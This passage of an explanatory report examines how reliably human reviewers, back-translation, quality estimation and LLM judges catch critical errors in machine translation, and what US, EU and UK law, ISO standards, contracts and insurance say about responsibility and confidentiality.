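| Scourneau and De Faria Pires | Translation students, natural GPT-5 draft | 15% | 57% |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires | Translation students, plain GPT-5 draft | 31% | 50% |
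| Sarti and colleagues | Professionals, planted critical errors | 44% | 43% |
| Minder and colleagues | Translators, linguists and students, research abstracts | 54% | 37% |
| Yamada | Students of English, major errors in a neural draft | 68% | 27% |
| Minder and colleagues | Researchers, abstracts in their own field | 72% | 24% |

The order of the rows does not rank the reviewers by skill, because they checked different texts. Students of English are surely not better than professional translators, but the students had to find 10 major errors in a text about Steve Jobs, while the professionals' 13 included wrong acronyms in scientific abstracts. The table's range is more useful, since none of these checks would have brought the chance of a remaining error below 20 percent.

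Yamada uses a catch rate of 85 percent as a professional standard, though it is not an industry requirement. The figure is the share of errors that post-editors corrected in a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes of English texts translated into Italian. Those post-editors left a relatively high number of accuracy errors uncorrected. A client could therefore hire a reviewer who catches 85 percent of errors but is much better at fixing grammar than at noticing wrong meanings.

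Reviewers also vary widely around the average. Yamada's students corrected from 40 to 90 percent of the major errors. The contract would have a 45 percent chance of a remaining error if the worst of them reviewed it, and a 10 percent chance if the best did. In the abstracts that Minder and colleagues examined, every critical error that survived post-editing was in one text by one person. The contractor assigns the reviewer, and the client may never learn who it was.

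### Would a second reviewer help?

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers missed errors at random, because people tend to miss the same ones. The six post-editors who worked without highlights fixed an average of 44 percent of the planted errors each. If their misses were random, two of them would together catch 68 percent. Across all possible pairs, the actual figure is 61 percent.

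In the contract, adding a second such reviewer would lower the chance of leaving a given error uncorrected from 43 to 32 percent. That improvement is worthwhile, but adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. All six together fixed 10 of the 13 errors, because none of them noticed three of the four wrong acronyms. Someone who knew the field might have noticed those immediately.

The calculation assumes that both reviewers start from the same draft. In a normal revision, the second reviewer sees the corrected version, which probably reads better. If smoother text makes reviewers less alert, the second check may catch fewer errors than calculated.

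### Would a cheap contractor's check work?

The linguists who did so well in the discharge-instruction study worked under fairly good conditions. They were professionals at a certified agency, each text was only about 75 words long, and the drafts were decent in most languages. They also recorded how long each text took, so they knew somebody would look at their work.

The linguists' average of 7.1 minutes comes to about 630 words an hour. A contractor who charges 3 cents a word for the finished translation would earn $19 an hour at that speed, before any agency took its share. In Armenian the linguists checked only 400 words an hour, which would earn the contractor $12. A careful check at 3 cents a word is possible where wages are low. Belgian agencies usually pay €50 per thousand words for post-editing, or about €31 an hour at 630 words, so a client who pays an ordinary rate can reasonably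 expect a careful check.

Length is another difference. At 630 words an hour, a 10,000-word contract takes about 16 hours, or two working days. The study can't show whether a linguist is still as careful near the end of that time, or whether she remembers what she called "the Supplier" at the start.

Some low-cost contractors surely check this carefully. But one who reads only the translation is doing what Volkart's students did, with less training and a reason to hurry. She would probably notice and correct "Drink water in a plentiful way" on the hospital's discharge sheet, but she would leave "Take ibuprofen" because it is good Vietnamese.

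## Can software find the errors instead?

Software can find many translation errors for far less than a reviewer costs, but no published test shows that it finds nearly all of the dangerous ones. Different methods miss different errors, so a contractor's promise of an "automatic quality check" tells the client little unless the contractor says which method it uses.

### Rules and glossaries

The oldest checks use fixed rules and no AI. The software checks that every number in the English sentence also appears in the Vietnamese one. If "500 mg" has become "50 mg", it flags the mismatch. It can do the same for units and names, and it processes a 10,000-word contract in seconds.

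Rule-based software finds only the kinds of errors someone has written a rule for. A rule that compares only digits misses wrong units and swapped numbers. Rules also flag correct translations, for instance when "twice" becomes "2 times" or a translator converts pounds to kilograms.

A glossary check uses a list of approved term pairs. When the English contains "antibiotic", the software looks for the approved Tigrinya word and flags the translation if it is missing. This would catch "antibiotic" mistranslated as "insecticide", even if the translation made the same mistake every time. But the check covers only the terms on the list, and it can raise false alarms in languages where words change their endings.

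"Take ibuprofen" passes all these checks because the drug's name is correct and there is no number to compare. A hospital could add a crude rule that sends every sentence containing "not", "no" or "never" to a person for review.

### How back-translation works

In back-translation, a system translates the Vietnamese back into English, and someone who reads only English compares the result with the original. The table shows one case where this works and one where it fails. The ibuprofen case is invented. Nigatu and colleagues found the "stool" mistranslation in Amharic, but the back-translation shown for it is invented, though likely.

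| Step | The error shows | The error cancels out |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Do not take ibuprofen | No bright red blood in your stool |
| What the target text means | Take ibuprofen | No bright red blood in your small chair |
| Back-translation | Take ibuprofen | No bright red blood in your stool |

In the second case, the return translation is correct, because the Amharic word means a small chair and "stool" is a good English word for that. Using a different system to translate back into English might not help, since it could also correctly choose "stool". A language model can also hide an error by fixing a sentence that makes little sense, such as by changing "blood in the chair" to "blood in the stool".

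Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. If the Vietnamese is right but the translation back into English is wrong, the English reader sees an error that isn't in the text the patient reads.

### How quality estimation works

Quality estimation software predicts a score for a translation from the source text and the translation, without a correct translation to compare against. Developers usually train it on translations that people have scored. Some versions also mark the words that are probably wrong. Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, found that 12 annotators thought a tool with such markings was less demanding than a spreadsheet, but did not measure whether the annotators caught more errors with it.

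A general quality score can miss critical errors. Zainaldin and colleagues compared their specialists' scores for translations of Galen with those of COMET, a related program that has the advantage of a human translation to compare against. ChatGPT's version of one drug recipe had 13 critical errors, and the specialists scored it 0 out of 100. COMET gave it 73.3, close to its average of 77.3 for the book's less difficult passages. For the translations of Galen's more general work, which were mostly good, COMET's scores were almost unrelated to the specialists'.

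### Can these checks help someone who cannot read the translation?

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested both methods on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help, then 35 saw a back-translation and 30 saw a quality estimate in words, such as "retains most of the meaning". Bilingual doctors had already judged the translations.

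The table gives the share of doctors who made the right decision on four translations that the bilingual doctors considered risky.

| Sentence | Risk | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which epilepsy medicines to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
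| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

Back-translation was clearly better for catching harmful errors. The quality estimates were better for recognising good translations, and they raised the doctors' overall score from 11.2 to 19.6, compared with a rise from 7.9 to 8.6 for back-translation. The score rewarded confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones. A hospital that chose its tool by this score would therefore have picked the one that let a greater number of dangerous sentences through. The doctors would have made the same choice, since they had more confidence in the quality estimates.

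The study is a few years old, and newer software might do better on both counts. The study also used sentences chosen partly for their difficulty, so its percentages do not apply to an ordinary discharge sheet.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran a similar test with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. They judged 20 translated sentences about COVID-19, half of which bilingual annotators considered safe to share. Each participant got one kind of help:

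- highlights on words that might be wrong
- a short assessment written by an LLM
- a back-translation
- a table of questions and answers

For the table, an LLM wrote questions about the English sentence and answered them twice, from the original and from the back-translation. If the original says not to take ibuprofen and the back-translation says to take it, the two answers differ, and the reader can see where. The table improved people's decisions most. The LLM's written assessment and the back-translation also improved them, but the highlights did not. Highlights and written assessments more often led people to abandon a correct decision.

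Even so, only 25 of the 73 participants got more than 70 percent of their decisions right overall, and guessing would have got about 50 percent right. They were also better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The table relies on back-translation, so it would not reveal the "small chair" error either.

### What do misses and false alarms cost?

The miss rate is the share of wrong sentences that a check passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct sentences that it flags. Suppose a hospital had used the quality estimates in the doctors' study and sent every sentence without the top label to a reviewer. This check would have passed 4 of the 13 translations that the bilingual doctors considered inadequate, a miss rate of 31 percent. Two of those 4 carried at least a moderate clinical risk. The check would also have flagged 5 of the 15 adequate translations, a false-alarm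 rate of 33 percent.

In a document of 1,000 sentences, 10 of them wrong, a check with those rates would flag about 7 wrong sentences and 330 correct ones. The reviewer would read a third of the document, find an error in roughly 1 of every 48 flagged sentences, and miss the other three errors. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may also start to skim.

For the example contract of 100 sentences, the chance that at least one error remains would fall from 63 to 27 percent if the reviewer fixed every error the software flagged, and to 48 percent if the reviewer fixed only half of them.

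The client can lower the miss rate by flagging more sentences, but this also produces more false alarms. This is usually worthwhile for a discharge sheet, where checking a false alarm takes someone a minute, but probably not for 500 customer reviews.

### Choosing what an expert should read first

A hospital that can't afford to have everything reviewed could use software to pick the riskiest passages for review. The most detailed evidence for this comes from ancient texts, so the numbers may not apply to discharge sheets and contracts.

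The cheapest method uses only the source text. Zainaldin and colleagues counted how many words in each passage of Galen were missing from a 10-million-word collection of Greek or appeared in it fewer than 50 times. Over 40 percent of the words were rare in the two recipes that all three models translated disastrously, compared with under 25 percent in every other passage. A contractor could run a count like this before translating anything. It is better at flagging likely disasters than at ranking ordinary passages, because the strong correlation between rare words and quality weakens to −0.71 without those two recipes. It also can't show whether a particular translation is wrong.

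*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) compared several methods of ranking translations by risk of error without using a human translation. It tested them on English translations of Pali scriptures by three LLMs. The main sample had 3,000 translations and deliberately included many risky ones. Three stronger models, which could consult a published human translation, labelled 207 of the 3,000 as having major errors. The table shows how many of those 207 each method placed in the riskiest fifth of the sample. Random selection would find about 20 percent of them.

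| Method | Major errors found |
|---|---|
| Back-translation into Pali | 67% |
| Rare wording, plus disagreement among the three translations | 71% |
| Scores from models about as strong as the translators | 79% |
| Scores from stronger models | 95% |

The last two methods use models as judges, here giving only a score from 0 to 100. The 95 percent figure overstates how well the stronger judges perform, because they were the same three models that had decided which translations were wrong. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 of the translations by hand and found 91 major errors. The fifth that the stronger judges rated riskiest contained 74 percent of these errors, compared with 56 percent for the weaker judges.

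When the stronger judges pick out the riskiest tenth of translations, the share of major errors they catch drops from 81.6 percent with the models' labels to 47.3 percent with the human labels. The drop exaggerates how much worse they did, because a tenth of the 500 human-labelled translations is only 50, and 91 had major errors, so the judges could have caught 55 percent at most. Of the 50 they picked, 43 did have a major error. The comparison for the riskiest fifth is fairer, although the human-labelled sample included extra cases where the models were likely to be wrong.

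A judge model that flags a fifth of the text and catches three-quarters of the major errors would save an expert a lot of time. But the judge worked best when it was a stronger model than the translator, and a contractor who already translates with the best available model has no stronger one to use.

### Why do different models miss the same errors?

Another check is to have several models translate the same text and look for disagreement. If two models each got 1 percent of sentences wrong, independently of each other, both would be wrong about the same sentence only once in 10,000. Real models' errors are not independent, because developers train the models on much of the same public text. A drug name that is rare in one model's training data is probably rare in the others' too. If a second model makes half of the same errors as the first, comparing their translations will miss that half.

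The studies of ancient texts show this overlap. All three of Zainaldin's models failed on the same two recipes. In Metzger's main sample, the tenth that the weaker judges rated riskiest contained 127 major errors, but the stronger judges had already found 122 of them, so adding the weaker judges would have caught only five more. The problem is even more obvious when a model checks its own translation. If it translated *demandeur* as "requester", it will probably accept "requester" on a second reading.

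Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested medical leaflets in five steps, with each later step meant to address a weakness in an earlier one. Four were the back-translation, its repeat with different models, the comparison with professional translations and the count of English terms. The remaining step compared the models' translations with one another. The translations were very similar, averaging 0.946 on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning, with Haitian Creole lowest at 0.934. Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that a model with systematic errors would have stood out from the rest, which is true only if the others don't make the same errors.

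All the steps except the count of English terms also rely on automatic similarity scores, which can miss a lost "not". Measuring similarity in four ways doesn't remove that weakness. A hospital could not compare a new discharge sheet with a professional translation, because it would not have one yet.

### Can a model repair the errors it finds?

*Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon to translate online shopping text. One model translates a sentence from English. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the translation along with similar sentences from the company's past translations, lists the errors and suggests a fix for each. A third model makes only those changes.

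For German, this raised the COMET score from 86.4 to 89.9. Without the past translations, the score reached only 86.6, so nearly all of the gain came from showing the model how the company had translated similar text. Amazon had at least 135,000 past sentences per language to draw on. A small clinic would have far fewer, though a good glossary might provide some of the benefit.

When Wang and Wu ran a second round of repair on the German text with seven models, the score fell with five, stayed the same with one and rose slightly with one. The effect of even the first round is hard to assess in some languages. In Italian, COMET rose by 3.7 points, but a similar score that does not use a reference translation fell by 1.7. COMET's references came from the same collection as the examples, so the rise may partly reflect copying of the company's usual wording. Neither score measures how many critical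 errors the system fixed or introduced.

Models given more freedom to edit change far more than they need to. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) asked six open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download, to edit human translations of news, fiction, social media and speech. The models changed between 87 and 99 percent of the segments, compared with 52.2 percent for human editors working on the same drafts. The human editors were slightly more likely to change very literal segments, while the models were more likely to change freer, more idiomatic ones.

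Only the largest of Google's Gemma models improved on the human drafts, as measured by an automatic score. That score used the human editors' final versions as its reference, which favours the human drafts, so the models' edits may have been better than it suggests. The order of the work is a larger problem for a client. If a contractor has a linguist check a discharge sheet and then has a model polish it, the model may rewrite nearly every sentence, and nobody will have compared the delivered text with the English original.

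### Has any tool made human review unnecessary?

None of these tools has been shown to make human review unnecessary for critical text. Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that their methods can't replace it, and Metzger and Zainaldin's team conclude the same about theirs.

Showing that a tool could replace the reviewer would take a different kind of test, using known critical errors in the language and type of document the tool would check. To support a claim that it catches 99 percent of such errors, the tool would have to catch all of about 300. The doctors' study had only nine translations with at least a moderate clinical risk.

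The leading models of late 2026 are probably better at judging translations than the ones in these studies. They are also better at translating, and the errors they still make may be the ones that similar models are least able to detect.

Human reviewers also miss many errors, and none of these studies compared software with a reviewer on the same documents. The two may well miss different errors. In the planted-error experiment, for example, some professionals failed to correct a wrong number, an error that a simple automated rule should catch every time.

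## What do laws and professional standards require, and who answers for an error?

American hospitals must have a qualified person review any machine translation that matters to a patient's care. Few other clients have such a specific rule. The outcome of a dispute over a translated contract, court paper or set of accounts depends mostly on who signed the translation and what the contractor promised.

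### The rule for American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued detailed regulations under it in May 2024. The translation rule is in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of these is true:

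- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A consent form clearly needs review, as does a discharge sheet that says "Do not take ibuprofen," but a notice about visitor parking probably doesn't.

HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health care organisations, explains who counts as a qualified translator. The translator must have demonstrated that she can write and understand both languages. She must also be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised terms, and follow accepted ethical principles, including confidentiality. The definition does not mention a degree or certificate, but a nurse does not qualify merely by calling herself fluent in Vietnamese.

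Neither the regulation nor the letter sets a method or minimum time for the review. A hospital could comply and still hand out a dangerous sheet, because even professional post-editors miss many critical errors.

The duty falls on the hospital, not the contractor. If an agency secretly delivers raw AI output, the hospital has still given the patient a translation that no qualified translator wrote or reviewed. The hospital's good faith may help when HHS decides how to respond, because the regulation requires HHS to consider how effective the hospital's written language procedures are. A hospital that never asked its agency any questions would have less evidence to offer.

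HHS allows some flexibility in emergencies. An ambulance crew with no other way to communicate may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. For low-risk texts that need no review, a hospital should warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

A routine Friday afternoon discharge is much less urgent than an ambulance call, so a hospital can't safely assume that the exception lets it hand out an uncorrected AI translation and send a corrected version on Monday.

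### Is the rule still in force?

The rule was in force in late July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi had struck down the 2024 regulations' provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain in force. HHS also announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin, the category that covers language. The 2024 letter is nonbinding guidance, and HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) does not list it among the withdrawn documents.

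A change in how HHS applies a related law could make the translation rule easier to challenge. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on national origin in any programme with federal funding, and Section 1557 borrows that ban. In July 2026 HHS stopped treating policies as violations of Title VI merely because they affect one group more than another, so it now has to find intentional discrimination. A hospital might argue that Section 1557 can't require more than Title VI does. The July announcement does not mention the translation rule, and a court would have to decide whether the argument works.

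Patients can also sue under Section 1557, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that they cannot recover damages for emotional distress. A patient who was frightened but not physically hurt by a bad translation would therefore have little to claim under this law.

### Could the rule leave some patients with nothing?

Critics can reasonably object that the rule may harm the people it is meant to protect. If a hospital can't find a qualified Tigrinya translator before a patient goes home, the rule bars it from giving him an unreviewed machine translation, so he leaves with a discharge sheet in English. Anyaegbuna and colleagues write that hospitals often use professional translation selectively, with documented gaps for less common languages and for documents written quickly at discharge.

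Interpreters for these languages are scarce too. *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a bipartisan federal agency, quotes a community organisation in the Northeast that reports much longer waits for interpreters of African languages than for Spanish ones. The organisation says interpreters for some languages, including Afar and Nuer, are often unavailable.

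The objection is stronger because the evidence behind the rule is old. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, HHS reviewed the research and concluded that every study had found unacceptably high error rates. HHS proposed the rule in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so those studies tested older systems. The rule makes no exception for a model that has proved reliable in a particular language.

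Machine translation is often worst in the languages with the fewest translators. In the study by Martos and colleagues, Azure did far worse than the professional translators in Somali. The rule also lets hospitals use a machine for the first draft. Brewster's team found that correcting a machine draft in Somali was much faster than translating from scratch, so the same few translators could cover many more patients.

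A qualified interpreter can also read the English sheet to the patient over the phone. For some patients this is better than any document. A community organisation in North Carolina told the Commission that very few native Wolof speakers can read the language.

The reply is convincing for Azure's Somali translations but weaker for Haitian Creole, because the leading models of 2025 did well on standard leaflets in that language, at least by automatic measures. A translation of that quality could easily be safer than an English sheet that the patient can't read. HHS could answer much of the objection by extending its emergency exception to routine discharges when no translator is available, provided the hospital has tested the model in that language and has someone check the sheet afterwards.

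Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* describes a more cautious start, suggested by Lopez and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford. Hospitals would begin with the documents and languages that a model handles consistently well, such as routine discharge summaries in Spanish, and might exclude surgical consent forms in Korean. This is sensible, but it would help Spanish speakers first, and they already have the most access to human translators.

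### US policy since English became the official language

In March 2025 President Trump declared English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo to all federal agencies, encourages them to consider offering services only in English where the law allows it. It also encourages "responsible use" of AI and machine translation to save money. Under the memo, if an agency considers a service in another language critical to its mission, the translation should be accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative.

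The memo has no equivalent of the review rule for hospitals. beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*, a repost of a Nextgov news article, notes that the memo gives little detail on managing the risks. The post also quotes stricter advice, that a competent human translator should check all translations, from digital.gov, a federal website for government staff.

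Under the memo, draft guidance was due within 180 days, by about January 10, 2026. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page still described the government's main language-access website as suspended until new guidance came out.

The order and memo apply to federal agencies and do not change the duties of organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, so hospitals must still follow Section 1557. Outside health care, recipients have lost much of the official advice on how to meet their duties. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance in March 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own in July 2026 (*Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients*, 2026). The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had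 recommended in May that agencies adopt quality controls for machine translation and AI.

### Certified and sworn translations

American immigration rules require a full English translation of any foreign-language document. The translator must certify that it is complete and accurate and that she is competent to translate from that language. The immigration courts have a similar rule. Neither rule requires a professional qualification or mentions machine translation, so a translator may start from a chatbot's draft if she can honestly sign the certification, which she can't do without being able to read the original.

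Federal courts have no single rule for translated documents. A party usually files a sworn statement in which the translator describes her qualifications and attests to the accuracy of her work. Secretly using raw AI output is therefore riskier in court documents than in a business letter, because the opposing lawyer may question the translator who signed the statement.

In Spain the foreign ministry appoints sworn translators, in France the appeal courts list them as experts, and in Germany the states authorise them. Since 2019, an EU regulation has made certified translations of certain public documents, such as birth certificates, valid across the EU if the translator is qualified to certify them in any member state.

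A sworn translator risks her official status if she stamps a chatbot's translation without reading it, so she has a stronger reason to check it than an anonymous freelancer does.

EU law also gives suspects in criminal cases a right to written translations of essential documents, such as the charges. The translations must be good enough for suspects to understand the case against them and defend themselves. The law sets no maximum error rate, so a court has to decide whether a particular translation was adequate.

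### Unregulated translators in Britain

*When results matter* (Robertson, 2026), written for the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, explains that Britain has no sworn translators and that anyone there can work as a translator without qualifications. NHS England advises staff to use professional interpreters with health care expertise for conversations between patients and clinicians who don't share a language. Its 2018 guidance for primary care also covers written text, and it recommends against tools such as Google Translate because nobody can assure their quality.

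In March 2025 a House of Lords committee published *Lost in translation?*, a report on interpreting and translation in the courts. Robertson quotes its conclusion that the service must be of a high standard so that language barriers do not disadvantage people in the legal process. A committee can press the government to act, but its reports don't bind courts or contractors.

Lawyers who rely on unchecked AI face clearer consequences than translators do. In June 2025 the High Court in London referred a trainee barrister and a solicitor to their regulators. The trainee had cited five cases that did not exist, and the solicitor's material contained 18 such cases. A translator who delivers invented content has no regulator. If she belongs to a professional body, it can expel her, but she can go on working.

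### What the ISO standards promise

The two main standards for translation companies come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. They are voluntary unless a contract requires them.

| | ISO 17100 (2015) | ISO 18587 (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Translation by a person | Full post-editing of machine translation by a person |
| Revision by a second person | Required | Not required |
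| Qualifications | A translation degree, another degree plus two years' experience, or five years' experience | Much the same |

ISO 17100 explicitly excludes post-edited machine translation. An agency that advertises the standard but has one freelancer correct ChatGPT's draft is not delivering an ISO 17100 translation, even if the work is excellent. The right standard would be ISO 18587, which requires one careful reader instead of two.

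Both standards set requirements for staff and procedures but no maximum number of errors, so ISO certification doesn't guarantee a particular level of accuracy. Separate certification bodies, not ISO itself, certify agencies by auditing their procedures and a sample of their jobs. Some agencies simply declare that they comply. Both editions predate ChatGPT, and ISO has been working on a revision of ISO 17100, so a claim of compliance should name the edition.

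### Who pays when a translation causes a loss?

No court appears to have published a decision on a client's claim for losses caused by a contractor's undisclosed use of machine translation. Lawyers therefore have to rely on general contract and negligence law, which varies by country.

| Who | Why they might have to pay | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | She broke a promise or checked carelessly | She may live abroad and have no insurance |
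| Agency | It sold the translation and usually answers for its subcontractors | Its terms may cap liability at the fee |
| Client | It gave the faulty document to a patient or customer | The injured person must prove that the translation caused the harm |
| Software maker | Its product made the error | Its terms disclaim accuracy and limit liability |

The wording of the contract matters most. If the agency promised human translation, using a machine breaks the contract even if the translation is perfect, though in that case the client has lost little beyond the difference in price. If the contract doesn't mention the method, the client usually has to show that the agency failed to take reasonable care. Delivering unedited machine output as finished work would be strong evidence of that failure. A post-editor who compared every sentence with the original and still missed one "not" would be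 easier to defend, since careful professionals miss errors too.

The client must also link the error to the loss. Suppose an agency charges $300 to translate a contract and drops the "not" from the liability clause, which costs the client $100,000. Under *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854 that courts in many countries still follow, the client can recover losses that follow naturally from the breach or that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. An agency that knew it was translating a liability clause would struggle to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. An agency that received only a few isolated sentences would have a better argument. Even if the client wins on this point, a valid liability cap in the agency's terms could reduce the award to $300.

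In the nearest decided case, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 after its website's chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A similar argument would probably also fail for a hospital that blamed a translation tool for a wrong dose. In BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings*, the law professor Argyri Panezi predicts that a court would look for a human to hold at fault.

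A dispute over undeclared AI can also end in a refund. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to return part of its roughly A$440,000 fee to the Australian government after a researcher found invented references in one of its reports. The original version did not disclose the use of an LLM. A large client can therefore get money back without going to court, but a clinic that paid $30 for a discharge sheet has much less leverage.

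### What do software terms and insurance leave uncovered?

Software makers take on little of the risk. BetaKit reports that Google tells people who publish unchecked translations to add a notice that no automated translation is perfect or is meant to replace human translators. In its terms for American consumers, OpenAI has told users to check the output and has capped its liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the last 12 months, whichever is higher. Under such a cap, a contractor with a free account who faced a $100,000 claim could expect to recover at most $100 from OpenAI.

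New EU product liability rules will soon give injured people another way to claim compensation. The rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient who took the wrong dose because of a mistranslation could in principle claim against the software's maker, whose terms cannot exclude this liability. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective, which may be hard if the maker had warned users to check every translation. A company that lost money on a mistranslated contract couldn't use these rules, because they don't cover purely financial losses.

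Professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions insurance in the United States, normally covers a translator's careless mistakes but usually excludes dishonesty. An insurer might therefore refuse to pay for an error in ChatGPT's draft if the freelancer had told the client that she translated everything herself, or had said on her insurance application that she didn't use AI.

Most of these policies cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the work was done. An error in a contract may surface only years later, when the freelancer has retired and stopped paying for cover. Some American insurers have also begun to exclude losses connected with generative AI. No published case seems to have tested how either kind of exclusion applies to undeclared machine translation, so an insurance certificate alone doesn't show that this risk is covered.

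### Pasting records into a public chatbot

A contractor can break confidentiality law even if the translation is perfect. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a translation agency that handles patient records for a hospital must sign a contract to protect them. It needs similar contracts with subcontractors that receive the records, which can include the company that runs the AI model. Consumer chatbots don't come with such a contract. A freelancer who pastes a named patient's discharge sheet into a consumer chatbot has probably disclosed it unlawfully, and the hospital may have to notify the patient.

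To make a record anonymous under HIPAA, a contractor has to do more than delete the name. One of the law's two methods requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including record numbers and exact dates such as the day of discharge. A contractor paid by the word has little reason to do this carefully.

Under European data protection law, an agency that processes personal data for a client may not pass it to another processor without the client's written authorisation. If the agency never mentions the chatbot, the client can't have specifically authorised it, although some contracts authorise subcontractors in general and require notice of new ones.

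Sharing a privileged document with an outsider can also end the client's right to withhold it from the other side. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers should get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into AI tools that learn from what users type. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's own exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because the tool's privacy terms gave him no reason to expect confidentiality. The judge did not decide whether a law firm's documents stay privileged if a translator uploads them without permission, but the firm could at least argue that it never agreed to the disclosure.

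The type of account makes a large difference. According to BetaKit, DeepL promises only its paying Pro subscribers that it will delete their texts and not train its models on them. Slator reports that, for patient records, Lopez and colleagues recommend a connection to the model that retains no data. Even then, the client must give permission and the required contracts must be in place.

The risk of exposing confidential text through online translation existed before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that Google searches turned up texts people had entered into the free service Translate.com, including dismissal letters, passwords and contracts from the oil company Statoil. The service itself had stored the texts online where anyone could find them; nobody had hacked it.

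## What should a client ask for, and how can it check what it receives?

A client should ask who will compare the translation with the source text and how long that person will have, and pay enough for that work. The amount of checking worth paying for depends on the document, the language and what readers would get without the contractor.

### What are the alternatives to a cheap contractor?

A client can instead hire a professional translator. Contracts in Californian health care typically price translation at 10 to 30 cents a word, depending on the language, the technical content and the deadline (Haynes, 2026, *AI and Language Access in Health Care*). At those rates, a 250-word discharge sheet would cost $25 to $75, unless the agency has a minimum charge. For a hospital, the wait of several days is often a bigger obstacle than the price.

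Some clients employ people who can correct machine drafts. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where about 70 percent of patients speak Spanish, interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating one patient's discharge papers. They now spend 5 to 10 minutes correcting drafts from an AI tool made by Jaide Health. In Jaide's own evaluation, based on the interpreters' feedback, more than 99 percent of the Spanish summaries were "medically acceptable".

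Five to ten minutes seems very short. The Spanish linguists who worked for Brewster and colleagues translated about 270 words an hour from scratch and corrected about 500. At those speeds, a text that took two hours to translate would take more than an hour to correct. The difference may arise because the hospital's papers contain a lot of repeated text, or because the two hours included other work. Even so, a hospital that copies this arrangement should measure what its reviewers miss as well as the time they save.

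A client should also test a bilingual employee before she reviews a translation. Stanford Health Care, for example, has a standard process for verifying clinicians' language skills. The test should match the task, because a test of spoken Spanish would not show that a nurse can check written Spanish.

If the client arranges nothing, readers may get the English text, or an employee may put it through a free tool.

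### What front-line staff already do

Lucas Nunes Vieira, a researcher at the University of Bristol, surveyed 2,520 British professionals for *Uses of AI Translation in Public Services* (2024). Most worked in health and social care, and the rest in legal services, emergency services and the police. A third had used machine translation at work. Google Translate was by far the most common tool, followed by ChatGPT and other chatbots, and over half reported using personal devices. For 72 percent of respondents, workplace training had never mentioned machine translation.

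Some of the uses were dangerous. The Chartered Institute of Linguists' *AI Translation in UK Public Services* lists consent forms, dosing instructions and information for patients' permanent health records. Staff also used machine translation for the most complex medical terms, which it is most likely to get wrong. Twenty-one respondents mentioned consent, although the survey had not asked about it.

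Most respondents did not speak the languages they needed, so their high satisfaction with the tools is weak evidence of accuracy. They came from a paid online panel, so the share among all British front-line staff could be higher or lower than a third.

Rules and training seem to be scarce elsewhere too. *Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings* reports a survey in which 43.6 percent of providers used personal devices for translation, but only 3.6 percent reported having guidelines from their institution and 2.7 percent had received training.

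Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, describes the British case of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old boy. A doctor used Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to tell Awaab's family to go to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. Awaab later died, and the coroner wrote that the family should have had clear instructions through an appropriate translator. Awaab had long been exposed to mould, so the case doesn't prove that a mistranslation killed him.

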